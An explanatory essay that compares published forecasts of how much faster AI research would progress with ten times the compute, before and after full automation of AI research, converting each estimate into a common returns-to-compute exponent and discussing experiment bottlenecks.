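# How much faster AI progress gets when compute grows tenfold, before and after AI research is automated

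## What "ten times the compute" and "faster progress" mean

AI improves when developers use more computing power, or compute, and when they find better ways to use the compute they have. Companies use compute both to train their systems and to test researchers' ideas for training better ones.

Suppose an AI company's supply of chips grew tenfold overnight while its staff stayed the same. Forecasters who have tried to estimate the effect mostly expect the company to advance a few times faster. Their estimates vary widely, and some expect progress to be nearly ten times faster once AI systems do all of the research.

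The answer matters for forecasts of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI, the improved systems do better research, and progress accelerates. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from Forethought, a research group that models such scenarios, counts a shortage of compute for experiments among the strongest objections to that forecast, but ultimately finds the objection unconvincing. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives dependence on compute as one reason experts disagree so widely. The answer also matters for regulation. Eth and Davidson point out in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that most proposals for governing AI work through hardware, for instance by tracking chips or requiring safety tests above a certain amount of training compute. Such rules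 go out of date quickly if most progress comes from software.

### Where the chips go

An AI company uses chips to train its main models (training compute), to try out research ideas (experiment compute) and to run models it has already trained (inference compute). It uses inference compute both to serve paying customers and to run the AI systems that help its own researchers.

Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference. The estimate is rough because it relies on documents that OpenAI showed to investors before the year was over. Only about $500 million of the $5 billion went to the final training runs that produced released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. *Final training runs account for a minority of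 R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts the share of final runs at 9.6% for OpenAI, and at 12.3% and 22.6% for the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. These are shares of spending. The final runs' share of calculations is probably somewhat higher, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often.

These proportions make "ten times the compute" ambiguous. On Epoch's figures, OpenAI could have made its 2024 final runs ten times larger for another $4.5 billion, which would have raised its total compute bill by about two thirds. Having ten times the chips for everything, as in the example above, is a far bigger change.

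Of these uses, inference for research has the least public information. OpenAI's launch post *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that the share of research compute used for internal coding inference grew 100-fold in six months, but it doesn't give the starting share. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) found no public data on how much AI companies spend on this kind of inference. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* guesses that a future company with automated research would use 5–10% of its compute to run the AI researchers, 35% for their experiments and 20% to generate training data.

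### Software progress and effective compute

Better methods count as software progress. Eth and Davidson use "software" for nearly everything apart from the hardware: the structure of a model, the algorithm that trains it, the data, the fine-tuning, and the tools and prompts that surround the finished model. Some of these improvements let a new system match an old one with less compute. Others let it do things that no earlier system could do, and those are much harder to measure. (How much progress was it when OpenAI turned GPT-3.5 into ChatGPT?)

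Researchers get around the problem by translating software into compute. Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. By one measure, algorithmic progress cut the training needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Multiplying efficiency by physical training compute gives effective compute:

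effective compute = physical compute × software efficiency

If a company triples its training compute while better algorithms double what each unit of compute can achieve, its effective compute has grown sixfold. This multiplication is approximate. Cunningham and colleagues cite Gundlach and others, who found that algorithms improved faster for very large training runs than for small ones. If so, chips and algorithms are not fully interchangeable.

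Davidson and Houlden, in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), estimate that effective compute has recently grown roughly tenfold a year, with about half of the growth from compute and half from software. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* uses a figure of about fifteenfold. The component estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected are consistent with either figure, and with faster growth. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year. Estimates for algorithms start at 1.5-fold a year for small training runs and 2.5-fold for the largest ones, and go as high as tenfold. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, effective compute grows tenfold in about seven months. Tenfold a year is therefore a rough figure for effective compute, but it is accurate enough for what follows.

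"Ten times the compute" in the opening question means ten times the physical compute, not effective compute, which already includes the software progress that the question asks about.

### What counts as full automation

AI research is fully automated when AI systems can do every research task that people at an AI company do, not just the coding. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) distinguishes an Automated Coder, which replaces a project's whole coding staff, from a Superhuman AI Researcher, which also matches the best human at choosing experiments and learning from them. Redwood Research proposes testing for full automation by removing all but five or ten of the people, allowing a little time for adaptation, and checking whether progress slows by less than 5%.

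While people do AI research, extra chips let them run more experiments and use better AI assistants. Once the research is automated, extra chips also add researchers, because the company can run more copies of its models.

Automation itself also speeds up progress, and this effect is separate from the speed-up due to more compute. Davidson and Houlden assume that AI replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which makes 900 times the research labour. Their median guess is that software progress would then run eight times faster than it did in 2020–2024, with no additional chips for experiments. This eightfold gain is relative to a company with human researchers, whereas the gain from tenfold compute is relative to the same company before its new chips arrive.

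### A higher level and a faster pace

Suppose the company uses all its new chips for a training run ten times larger than planned and leaves its software unchanged. Effective compute rises tenfold, which is about one year of progress at the recent rate of growth, so the company gets a model roughly a year ahead of schedule. This gain happens only once, and the following year the company advances at its old pace from a higher starting point.

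A speed-up changes every later year for as long as it lasts. After three years, the company with the single larger run has made four years of progress, measured at the old rate. A company whose overall progress was four times as fast would have made twelve, unless diminishing returns had slowed it down, which they may well do.

The one-off gain is still worth having. For AI systems near the level of top human experts, Redwood Research guesses that each tenfold increase in effective compute could allow three times as many copies, each running 1.25 times as fast, plus a gain in quality like that from the 1,000th best person in a profession to the 50th. It labels this estimate speculative. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* notes that OpenAI historically used about 100 times more training compute for each whole-number generation of GPT, except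 GPT-5, so a tenfold larger run is half of one such step on a log scale.

Once AI systems do research, the level of AI capability and the pace of progress affect each other, because a better model is a better researcher. Forethought's *Speed-up calculator* includes this effect by having an automated researcher's productivity rise as a power of the compute used to train it. Part of the value of a larger training run therefore comes later, as faster research.

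The pace of progress also needs a unit. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, interviewers asked AI researchers how much faster they would get through progress that normally takes ten years, and then asked about three years and about thirty. Modellers more often count doublings of software efficiency. In an appendix to *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, software doubles every six months when measured by training efficiency, but every three months when measured by how many parallel copies of a model would be equally useful. A speed-up is a ratio, so the unit cancels out as long as one measure converts to the other at a constant rate.

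### Returns to compute

Economists describe this kind of response with an elasticity, the percentage change in an output that follows from a one per cent change in an input while the other inputs stay put. If the elasticity is constant, the relation is a power function and the elasticity is its exponent. Write ε for the returns to compute. With n times the compute, research goes n^ε times as fast, and for a tenfold increase:

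speed-up = 10^ε

| Returns to compute (ε) | Speed-up from twice the compute | Speed-up from ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 7.9 |
| 1 | 2 | 10 |

Pace is proportional to compute if ε = 1 and doesn't depend on compute if ε = 0. The formula also applies to cuts in compute, so it can be used to compare forecasts that are phrased differently. Forethought reports that the researchers interviewed for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, thought they would progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute. Progress at 0.6 times the original pace after a tenfold cut implies an ε of about 0.22, which means a tenfold increase would make progress only 1.7 times as fast.

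That last step assumes that the exponent is the same whether compute grows or shrinks, but it may not be. A team that loses most of its chips drops its least promising experiments first, while a team that gains chips may run out of people to think up new ones. An ε measured around today's conditions could therefore be unreliable for a tenfold change in compute, and more so for a hundredfold change. Its value also depends on which compute grows. Multiplying only experiment compute by ten should speed up progress less than multiplying the chips for every use by ten.

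### A jump and a trend

Companies add chips steadily, and few will ever get ten times as many overnight. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, or tenfold in just under two years. Spending at the largest companies has grown at a similar rate. For example, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

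Software progress has sped up far less than the formula implies for this growth. With ε = 0.6, 3.3 times the compute each year would double the pace of progress each year. Cunningham and colleagues instead describe the historical rate of algorithmic progress as smooth and steady, even though the chips and researchers behind it multiplied. The usual explanation is that improvements get harder to find as software gets better, so growing inputs mostly go into keeping the pace up.

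The formula therefore covers only how the pace changes if compute jumps while the state of software, and with it the difficulty of the next improvement, stays the same. Today's pace already reflects steady growth in compute, so a company that just keeps up the usual growth should expect no speed-up from it.

### From software progress to total progress

Most estimates of ε concern software progress, and software is only part of AI progress. Converting one into the other takes a little arithmetic. If effective compute grows tenfold in a normal year and the two sources contribute equally, each of them multiplies it by about 3.2. Now let software progress run four times as fast while training compute grows as before. Software multiplies effective compute by 3.2 four times over, which makes 100, and training compute adds its usual factor of 3.2. The product is about 316, or two and a half tenfold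 steps, so the company makes two and a half years of progress in one. In general:

total speed-up = 0.5 + 0.5 × software speed-up

Even a tenfold software speed-up comes to only 5.5 times the total pace, and a twofold one to 1.5.

Forecasts that hold compute constant leave out the first 0.5, which comes from compute growth. Davidson and Houlden use this convention, so "3 years of progress in 1 year" in their results means six years of software progress. The choice of convention can shift a figure slightly without anyone noticing. Researchers in one survey guessed that full automation would make AI progress five times faster overall, which Forethought converted into a tenfold software speed-up. If training compute is still growing, the same guess implies a ninefold software speed-up.

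The even split between compute and software is an assumption. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithms improve threefold, software accounts for about 42% of progress. If algorithms improve tenfold, it accounts for about 60%. Across that range, a fourfold software speed-up makes overall progress 2.3 to 2.8 times as fast.

The company with ten times its chips gets both kinds of gain. With ε = 0.6, the even split, and compute that keeps growing from the new level at the usual rate, faster software research raises the company's total pace to 2.5 years of progress a year. The tenfold larger training run adds one more year when it finishes. If it finishes within twelve months, the company makes 3.5 years of progress in the first year and at most 2.5 in the second. Treating the first year's figure as the new pace would overstate the pace by 40%.

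## The published estimates and what each one measures

Few people have put a number on the returns to compute. Most of the figures come from comment threads in which a handful of forecasters question one another's models, and they differ in which compute grows and who does the research. A formula puts them on one scale. If k times the compute makes research s times as fast, then

ε = log s / log k

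Unless a forecaster stated them directly, the values of ε and the tenfold equivalents below are arithmetic on the published figures.

### Eight times faster, or half a year more

When Forethought posted Davidson and Houlden's paper to the online forum LessWrong, a reader asked why its model holds compute constant, since compute would probably keep growing two- to fourfold a year. Davidson replied with a conservative rule that growth in compute would keep adding its usual half year of progress to each calendar year. For example, four years of progress in one calendar year would become four and a half.

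The reader thought Davidson's half year was far too little. The reader expected that after full automation "AI progress will be approximately linear in compute", and that ten times the compute would make progress about eight times faster overall (ε = 0.90). This speedup multiplies whatever pace the automated researchers have already reached, whereas Davidson's rule adds the same half year at any pace.

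Davidson said they agreed. His first reply had also included a more aggressive version, in which extra compute speeds up the software research itself. Three times the training compute would double the pace, and the pace could triple if the company also had three times the compute for running its AI researchers. He called this "roughly linear", but he was unsure how long the faster pace would last.

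The reader's eightfold gain would come on top of the eightfold gain that Davidson and Houlden expect from automation itself.

"Overall" in the reader's comment means total AI progress, but after automation that is nearly the same as software progress. If automation has already made software progress eight times as fast, then with the even split between compute and software, total progress runs at 4.5 times its old pace. Speeding up total progress another eightfold would require an 8.9-fold speedup in software progress, so ε would be 0.95 instead of 0.90. The reader gave no derivation and didn't specify which uses of compute would grow, though the natural reading is all of them.

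### Where the fourfold figure comes from

Davidson's threefold example is based on another figure from the same discussion. In his model, ten times the effective training compute makes researchers' progress four times faster, so ε is 0.60. Tripling the compute then speeds up progress by a factor of 3^0.60, or 1.94, which he rounded to 2. Starting from the rounded numbers instead gives an ε of 0.63 and a 4.3-fold speedup from ten times the compute. Both results come from the same estimate, which Davidson warned might be aggressive.

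The fourfold figure can be reproduced from two median assumptions in Forethought's paper. One is Davidson and Houlden's estimate that doubling training efficiency is as useful as doubling the number of parallel copies of the old model twice. Small machine-learning experiments suggested about 1.7 doublings, and studies of human productivity suggested about 2.5. At two doublings, a tenfold gain in effective training compute is as useful as running 100 times as many copies.

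The other assumption converts copies into pace. Researchers who work side by side duplicate some of each other's work, and they also need compute to test their ideas. The paper assumes that twice as many parallel researchers make software progress only 2^0.3 times as fast, or about 1.2 times. A hundredfold increase therefore gives

100^0.3 ≈ 4

The exponent of 0.3 is much less well supported than the conversion into copies. Half of it comes from the parallelisation penalty, for which the authors know of no good evidence, and half from an assumption that labour and experiment compute matter equally. They let the exponent vary between 0.15 and 0.6. With ten times the effective training compute, progress becomes twice as fast at the low end and 16 times as fast at the high end, so "four times faster" is the middle of a very wide range.

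One critic in the thread objected to this kind of estimate. The critic wrote that the paper didn't justify its penalty for parallel labour, and that half of the inputs to another of its main estimates came from asking five lab employees to guess. The critic worried that the formal presentation would make such guesses look like evidence. Davidson answered that the model was only four lines of code, and that writing the assumptions down let other people change them and see the effect. Both have a point about the fourfold figure, since anyone can recalculate it in a minute and see how little constrains it.

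A tenfold increase in effective compute speeds up progress more when it comes from better algorithms than when it comes from more chips. Both produce a more capable model, but with better algorithms that model also needs less compute to run than one of the same quality built with the old methods. Davidson and Houlden count this saving as half a doubling of the number of copies for each doubling of training efficiency. If a company trains on ten times the chips with unchanged algorithms, it doesn't get the saving, so each doubling of compute is equivalent to 1.5 doublings of copies instead of two, and the speed-up from the tenfold increase falls from 4 to about 2.8. Davidson used the same exponent for effective and physical compute in his reply, which probably slightly overstated the effect of adding chips.

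With ten times the inference compute, the company can also run ten times as many copies of its AI researchers. With the same exponent of 0.3, this gives a speed-up of 10^0.3, or about 2. Multiplying this by the 4 from training gives 8, the forum reader's number. For three times the compute, the product is 2.7, so Davidson's "could bump to 3X" is rounded up. The fourfold and eightfold estimates are compatible because the first holds the compute for running researchers constant and the second increases it tenfold. With the lower training figure of 2.8, the eightfold estimate falls to 5.6. None of these products includes extra compute for experiments, which should raise them.

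### A check against human researchers

Davidson compared his fourfold figure with estimates of the value of talent from a survey of AI lab researchers for *AI 2027*. Their answers implied that a company would make progress 2.5 times as fast if top researchers replaced its actual staff, and 6.25 times as fast if they replaced a staff of only median researchers.

Davidson connects talent to compute using an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Greenblatt guesses that a millionfold increase in effective compute would raise AI researchers by eight factors of ten in professional rank. Moving from 1,000th best in the world to 100th best is one factor of ten. To extend the scale beyond the best person in the world, Greenblatt imagines picking the best person from ten Earths.

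Forethought's paper places the median researcher at a leading company at roughly 1,000th in the world, three factors of ten below the top. On Greenblatt's scale, eight factors of ten in rank take six in compute, so three take 2.25. If the gain over that distance is 6.25-fold, the gain for each tenfold increase in compute is

6.25^(1/2.25) ≈ 2.3

Davidson reported 2.2, which gives an ε of 0.34.

Davidson first answered 1.5 because he used the 2.5-fold gain. Another reader pointed out that the 6.25-fold gain is the right comparison, because a better AI model improves every copy at once. A real company already employs some top researchers, so replacing its staff with top people helps less than replacing a staff of uniformly median researchers. Davidson accepted the correction. The reader added that even 2.2 didn't rule out the original figure of 4, which would still fall inside a 90% interval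 with reasonable error bars.

The remaining gap is smaller than it looks because, as Davidson noticed, Greenblatt's estimate puts part of the extra compute into more copies and faster thinking, while the 2.2 counts only the gain in quality. In Davidson and Houlden's model, pace rises with the 0.3 power of the number of copies and the 0.5 power of thinking speed. Greenblatt's threefold gain in copies and 1.25-fold gain in speed therefore multiply the pace by 1.4 and 1.1, which raises the 2.2 to about 3.4. The adjusted comparison is no longer independent, because it uses exponents from the model being tested.

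Both figures also extrapolate from human researchers to systems better than any human. One reader pointed out that nobody has data on superhuman researchers. A system that had absorbed the whole internet might easily find many ideas that no number of ordinary researchers could reach. Davidson measures how much a small improvement within the human range speeds up research, and assumes that each further improvement of the same size speeds it up by the same factor. He conceded that this could give too low an estimate. He guessed that a survey comparing the tenth-best researcher with the best, instead of the median with the best, would have produced a figure above 2.2.

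### More chips compared with faster chips

In a note about why progress would speed up after full automation, Greenblatt also argued that recent progress owes much more to growing compute than to growing staff. Compute for training and for developing algorithms has grown about fourfold a year, and headcount about threefold. He estimated that tripling the staff only doubles the labour, because companies have to hire from a thinning pool and train the new people. Because those people work in parallel, he estimated that this doubling speeds up progress no more than having the existing staff work 1.3 times as fast.

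For chips, the loss from having more of them instead of faster ones is much smaller. Greenblatt first wrote that, at today's margins, four times as much compute is nearly as good as compute that runs four times as fast. When asked why, he explained that companies can spread training over many chips with little loss, and that developers have settled on methods that suit this. Getting a single answer out of a trained model faster is harder, but he said four times the compute still at least doubles the speed. Overall, he estimated that four times as much compute is as useful as chips that are two to four times faster, and guessed a bit over three.

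If quadrupling the number of chips has the same effect as making each chip three times as fast, then ε is 0.79, and having ten times as many chips has the same effect as making each chip 6.2 times as fast. At the ends of Greenblatt's range, the 6.2 becomes 3.2 and 10.

This exchange rate between more chips and faster chips gives a speed-up in research only if the rest of the research process speeds up with the chips. Human researchers don't think faster when their chips run faster, so while they do the research, chips that run three times as fast will speed up progress less than threefold. AI researchers would speed up, because they run on the same chips as their experiments. If every chip in an automated company ran three times as fast, the company would do in one month what used to take three, unless it had to wait for something outside its computers.

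### The estimates on one scale

The table also includes the earlier conversion of the *AI 2027* interviews.

| Estimate | Which compute changes | Who does the research | Basis | ε | Speed-up from ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum reader: 10x compute, 8x pace | Not stated, probably all | AI | Judgement | 0.90 | 8 |
| Davidson: 3x compute, 3x pace | Training and inference | AI | Judgement, built on the fourfold figure | 1.00 | 10 |
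| Davidson: 3x compute, 2x pace | Training | AI | The fourfold figure, rounded | 0.63 | 4.3 |
| Davidson: 10x compute, 4x pace | Effective training compute | AI | Small experiments, productivity studies and judgement | 0.60 | 4 |
| Davidson's check: 10x compute, 2.2x pace | Effective training compute, quality gains only | AI, extrapolated from people | Survey and judgement | 0.34 | 2.2 |
| Greenblatt: 4x the chips worth 3x faster chips | All, at today's margins | AI, if read as a speed-up in research | Judgement | 0.79 | 6.2 |
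| *AI 2027* interviews: a tenth of the compute, 0.6x pace | Researchers' compute | People | Interviews | 0.22 | 1.7 |

The rows measure different things, so an average of the last column would mean very little. Much of the spread comes from how many uses of compute each forecaster allowed to grow. Davidson's check includes only the gain from better researchers, his fourfold figure includes all the gains from better training, and his threefold speed-up adds the extra copies. The interviews differ from the other rows because they were about people and about losing compute.

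The table also has fewer independent estimates than rows. Davidson's three figures come from one calculation, the check on that calculation relies partly on Greenblatt, and the forum reader offered only a general expectation. Agreement between the numbers mostly reflects the same few people reasoning in similar ways.

None of the seven estimates is a direct measurement. That would require comparing how fast two similar AI companies improved their software, or how fast one company did before and after a sudden change in its supply of chips. The experiments and productivity studies behind the fourfold figure come closest, but they measure how much more useful a better model or a better worker is. Converting that into the pace of research depends on the exponent of 0.3. With an exponent of 0.2, ten times the effective training compute would make automated research 2.5 times faster, and with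 0.4 it would be 6.3 times faster.

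## What more compute buys while people do the research

Most of these estimates describe companies where AI systems already do the research. When people still do it, extra chips let them run more or larger experiments, or get results sooner. How much that helps depends on what is slowing the researchers down.

### From an idea to a better model

Machine-learning researchers usually have to test an idea to find out whether it will improve a model. Forethought has an imagined sceptic say, "You need to actually run the experiments to know what works." A researcher with an idea, say a new way of choosing training data, first writes the code for it, then trains one small model with the change and one without it, and compares them. If the change helps, the team repeats the comparison on larger models, because some gains shrink or vanish as models grow. Ideas that still help in the larger models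 go into the company's next main training run.

Suppose a team tests 100 ideas at one unit of compute each, the best ten again at ten units each, and the best of those at 100 units. That takes 300 units. With 3,000 units, the team could test 1,000 ideas in the same way. But someone has to think of the other 900 and write the code for them, and the team presumably tried its most promising ideas first. Researchers told Forethought's interviewers that small experiments usually have to wait for someone to write the code.

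The team could also keep its 100 ideas and make every test ten times larger. That takes little extra coding, and the results better predict what will work in the main training run. Making the tests larger stops helping once they predict the main run reliably, and the team still has only 100 ideas.

Or it could get the same results sooner. One interviewee said experiments already sit in a backlog. A project might need two weeks of human work, a week in the queue and a week of running time. Ten times the chips could clear the queue and, if the experiment splits perfectly across them, cut the running time to a tenth of a week. The project would then take 2.1 weeks instead of four, making it 1.9 times as fast. Even unlimited compute couldn't make it more than twice as fast, because the two weeks of human work would remain.

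A company would divide its new chips among all of these uses and gain more than it would from any one alone. Its progress would still speed up by much less than tenfold as long as people had to supply the ideas and interpret the results.

### What five researchers expected

In March 2024, Forethought asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies what would still hold back a company with vastly more labour. In the scenario, the company has 30 fast AI copies of each employee, as in Davidson and Houlden's paper. Its compute for training and experiments keeps growing at the usual rate, and it has enough additional compute to run the copies.

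| Researcher | Normal progress, and the time it would take in the scenario | Implied speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years in 2; 10 years in 4–5; 30 years in 10 | 1.5; 2–2.5; 3 |
| 2 | 5 years in 1.5 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 60 years in 3 | 20 |
| 4 | 3 years in 0.3; 10 years in 3–4 | 10; 2.5–3.3 |
| 5 | 3 years in 1; 10 years in 1–2 | 3; 5–10 |

Forethought sums up the answers as a speed-up of between 2 and 20 times from 900 times the labour, although Researcher 1 expected only 1.5 times for the first three years' worth of progress. That range implies that the pace of research rises with labour to the power of 0.10 to 0.44. Something other than labour must be limiting research, and most interviewees thought it was the time experiments take to run. The interviewers didn't ask what ten times the chips would do, so the answers suggest that compute matters a lot but don't show how much.

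The interviewees also disagreed about how the speed-up would change over time. Researcher 4 expected it to fall from a factor of ten to about three as the company moved from three years' worth of progress to ten years' worth, while Researchers 1 and 5 expected it to rise. The sample was only five people, all from the interviewers' professional networks, so it can't show which pattern is more typical. Forethought thinks the sample best represents researchers who expect fairly quick progress over the next decade.

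Coding has become much faster since then. Anthropic, which makes Claude, reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, estimates that this makes each researcher about 2.8 times as productive. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that a line of code is worth as much now as it was then. Kwa doubts the second assumption, because AI systems may write longer code for the same job and people may ask them for code that hardly matters. Even with a smaller gain, staff could prepare experiments faster, so extra chips should be worth more to a company today than at the time of the interviews.

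### What the AI Futures Model assumes

AI Futures Project's model expresses these limits as an equation. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) introduced the model and explains that the group's previous one counted only labour as an input to software progress. Adding experiment compute delayed the median forecast for full automation of coding by about a year. In the new model, further improvements in automated coding matter less and less, because the company runs short of compute to test what its coders produce.

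The model multiplies two quantities to get research effort. One is research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them. The other is experiment throughput, which depends on experiment compute C and coding labour L, both measured here relative to today:

throughput = (α·c^ρ + (1 − α)·l^ρ)^(1/ρ), where c = C^0.65 and l = L^0.5

The exponents, 0.65 for compute and 0.5 for coding labour, build in diminishing returns, so ten times the compute counts as only 4.5 times as much, and ten times the labour as 3.2 times. The weight α sets how much compute matters relative to labour. The constant ρ, which is −0.155 by default, sets how well more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. At any given state of software, the pace of software progress is proportional to research effort.

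A reader's summary beneath the post lists these defaults. It also gives the modellers' 90% interval for how many times as fast research would be with unlimited coding labour, which is 2 to 201. Its midpoint on a log scale is about 20, which puts α at 0.63. The other values in the table are calculated from these figures, with research taste held constant.

| Change from today | Pace of software progress, relative to today |
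|---|---|
| A tenth of the experiment compute | 0.38 |
| Ten times the experiment compute | 2.5 |
| 100 times the experiment compute | 5.5 |
| Unlimited experiment compute | About 600 |
| Ten times the coding labour | 1.5 |
| Unlimited coding labour | 20 |

The value for unlimited compute has little practical meaning. Reaching even 20 times today's pace through compute alone would take about 7,000 times today's compute, and the limit depends heavily on how much unlimited labour is assumed to speed up research. Unlimited compute would make research 2.5 million times as fast if unlimited labour made it only twice as fast, but 42 times as fast if unlimited labour made it 201 times as fast.

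The value for ten times the compute is much more stable. It rises to 3.8 with the low figure for labour and falls to 1.9 with the high one. This makes sense because compute must be the scarcer input if unlimited labour would achieve little. These figures keep the other constants at their defaults, and many of the model's values are intuitive guesses, according to the post. One of the modellers notes that the model doesn't yet deal properly with limits on serial speed. When one experiment has to finish before the next can start, extra chips would help less than the equation implies.

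Most other estimates of the speedup from ten times the compute, for companies with human researchers, are higher than 2.5. One forecaster inferred a compute exponent of about 0.43 from the *AI 2027* survey, which gives a speedup of 2.7, although the interview answers about losing nine tenths of the compute implied a smaller effect. Kwa uses a formula from Greenblatt in which research speed is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, which gives 2.8. Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* uses a compute exponent of about two thirds. That would give 4.6 if research speed rises in proportion to the combined input of labour and compute, and less if there is a further penalty for doing research in parallel.

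### Gains that appear only at scale

All of these formulas treat compute as a single quantity, whether it goes to a thousand small tests or one huge one. Forethought's interviewees disagreed about whether small tests can replace large ones. The interviewers asked how much faster the experimental part of a project would go if AI researchers always chose the smallest workable scale. Researcher 1 said 5%, and Researcher 3 said ten times.

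One interviewee pointed out that some techniques fail on small models but work on large ones. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2. A company that had tried it only on models that small might have dropped it.

In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest post for Epoch AI, Josephson (2025) tried to measure how common such cases are. His team at the University of Chicago sorted known advances into compute-independent ones, which already help at small scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help only at large scale. They then added several advances to a reduced, 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and measured the compute-equivalent gain. A gain of two means the improved model predicts text just as accurately with half the training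 compute.

Three compute-independent advances together made training about 3.5 times more efficient: layer normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network at a steady size; rotary embeddings, which encode the order of words; and FlashAttention, which makes better use of a chip's memory. For compute-dependent advances, Josephson quotes gains of 10 to 50 times or more, and he estimates that they account for perhaps 99% of historical efficiency gains. If that is right, a company that can run only small experiments will miss most of the possible gains.

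The comparison is weaker than it looks. The team measured the 3.5 on one small model but took the 10 to 50 from published work on much larger ones. Almost all the compute-dependent advances it found were the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, or derived from it, so the 99% depends largely on a single invention. The team also left out everything after the initial training, such as reinforcement learning, where developers often run many experiments on smaller models.

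Needing scale to discover an advance is also different from needing scale to benefit fully from it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a blog post whose author admits no experience of training language models, draws on research by Gundlach and others. In its account, switching from the LSTM, an older design, to the transformer made a huge difference as early as 2017–2018, and the advantage grew with model size. By Josephson's own definition, an advance that helps at small scale and helps more at large scale is compute-independent. Researchers could have found such an advance with modest experiments, although only companies with large training runs would have benefited fully.

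The same post gives a better example of a discovery that needed large experiments. Until 2022, developers split their training compute poorly between making models larger and training them on more data. The correction, known as Chinchilla scaling, matters much more for large models, and finding it required training many large models with different settings. The post suggests that both facts delayed the discovery.

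Davidson doubts that large experiments matter so much. He argues that researchers can extrapolate from smaller ones, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though fewer experiments now come close to the size of the largest training runs. Josephson answers that a leading company's "small" experiment may now use dozens or hundreds of top-end chips. That is far more compute than researchers had a few years ago, and it may be enough to reveal which ideas will work at full scale. Josephson's reply is plausible but partly supports Davidson's view, because if mid-sized experiments are enough, a company doesn't need to test its ideas at full size.

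Where full-size tests are necessary, the effect of extra chips depends on whether the company also uses them to train larger main models. OpenAI's final training runs used about a tenth of its research and development compute in 2024, so the rest was enough for at most nine more sets of runs of the same size. With ten times the compute and main models no larger than before, there would be enough for about a hundred. If the company also made its main models ten times larger, there would be enough for only nine at the new size. Companies have mostly grown their main models along with their compute, which may be why experiments near full size remain scarce even as companies buy more chips.

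### How much of past progress compute explains

At first glance, the history of AI appears to show that more compute speeds up progress. Greenblatt compares fourfold yearly growth in compute with staff growth worth only a 1.3-fold speed-up. He concludes that it is fair to credit compute with the large majority of recent progress, mostly because it let companies run more experiments. With his growth rates, compute accounts for 81% of the yearly growth in research input under the formula that Kwa quotes. Ho and Whitfill's figures, with growth rates of 1.3 for compute and 0.85 for labour, put compute's share at about 76%.

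Compute gets most of the credit, despite its modest returns, because it grew much faster than useful labour did. In Greenblatt's formula, fourfold growth in compute multiplies research input by only 1.9, and ten times the compute would make research only 2.8 times as fast.

The 81% depends heavily on two discounts Greenblatt applies to the growth in staff, and nobody has measured either one well. Without them, tripling the staff would count as much as making everyone three times as fast, and compute's share would be 51%. The discount for hiring less able people and training them raises the share to 62%, and the discount for working in parallel raises it to 81%.

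A more basic difficulty is that compute, staff and algorithms all grew together. A company that doubles its chips and its researchers in the same year, and then finds better algorithms, can't tell how much each contributed. Better algorithms also lead to more chips and staff, because they make AI more useful and so attract money. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to separate these effects with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. When they related progress to total research compute, labour seemed able to replace compute. When they allowed for the growing size of the largest models, and so of the experiments needed to improve them, labour seemed unable to replace it.

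Some of what is measured as algorithmic progress may actually come from growth in compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a hypothetical example in which the transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times larger at the scale of 2025 than at that of 2018. A developer who switched to transformers in 2018 and then only trained larger ones would seem to have made tenfold algorithmic progress, about 39% a year, without any new ideas. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that a handful of scale-dependent changes could explain much of the measured gain in efficiency, and that better data could too. To the extent that growth in compute explains the gain, recent experiments contributed less than the usual figures imply, and larger training runs contributed more.

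*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) goes further than Greenblatt and assumes that experiment compute alone drives algorithmic progress. To support its model, it compares large and small models within two families, Llama and Qwen. The length of the tasks a model can complete rises steadily with the compute used to train it, at the same rate in both families. Models in a family share most of their algorithms, so comparing them is a good way to isolate the effect of training compute. But the comparison doesn't test the paper's assumption, because it can't show whether companies found those algorithms through more experiments or more researchers.

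The best reply to the objection is that there are reasons besides the trends to expect compute to matter. Researchers describe experiments waiting for chips, some ideas have been shown to need large models, and a company that hires quickly has to train its recruits and coordinate their work. The growth rates then set a rough bound. On Greenblatt's figures, for staff to have contributed as much as compute, making people 1% faster would have had to help about five times as much as adding 1% to compute. Without any of his discounts, the two would have had to help about equally. A large role for compute is therefore likely, but this evidence doesn't determine its exponent.

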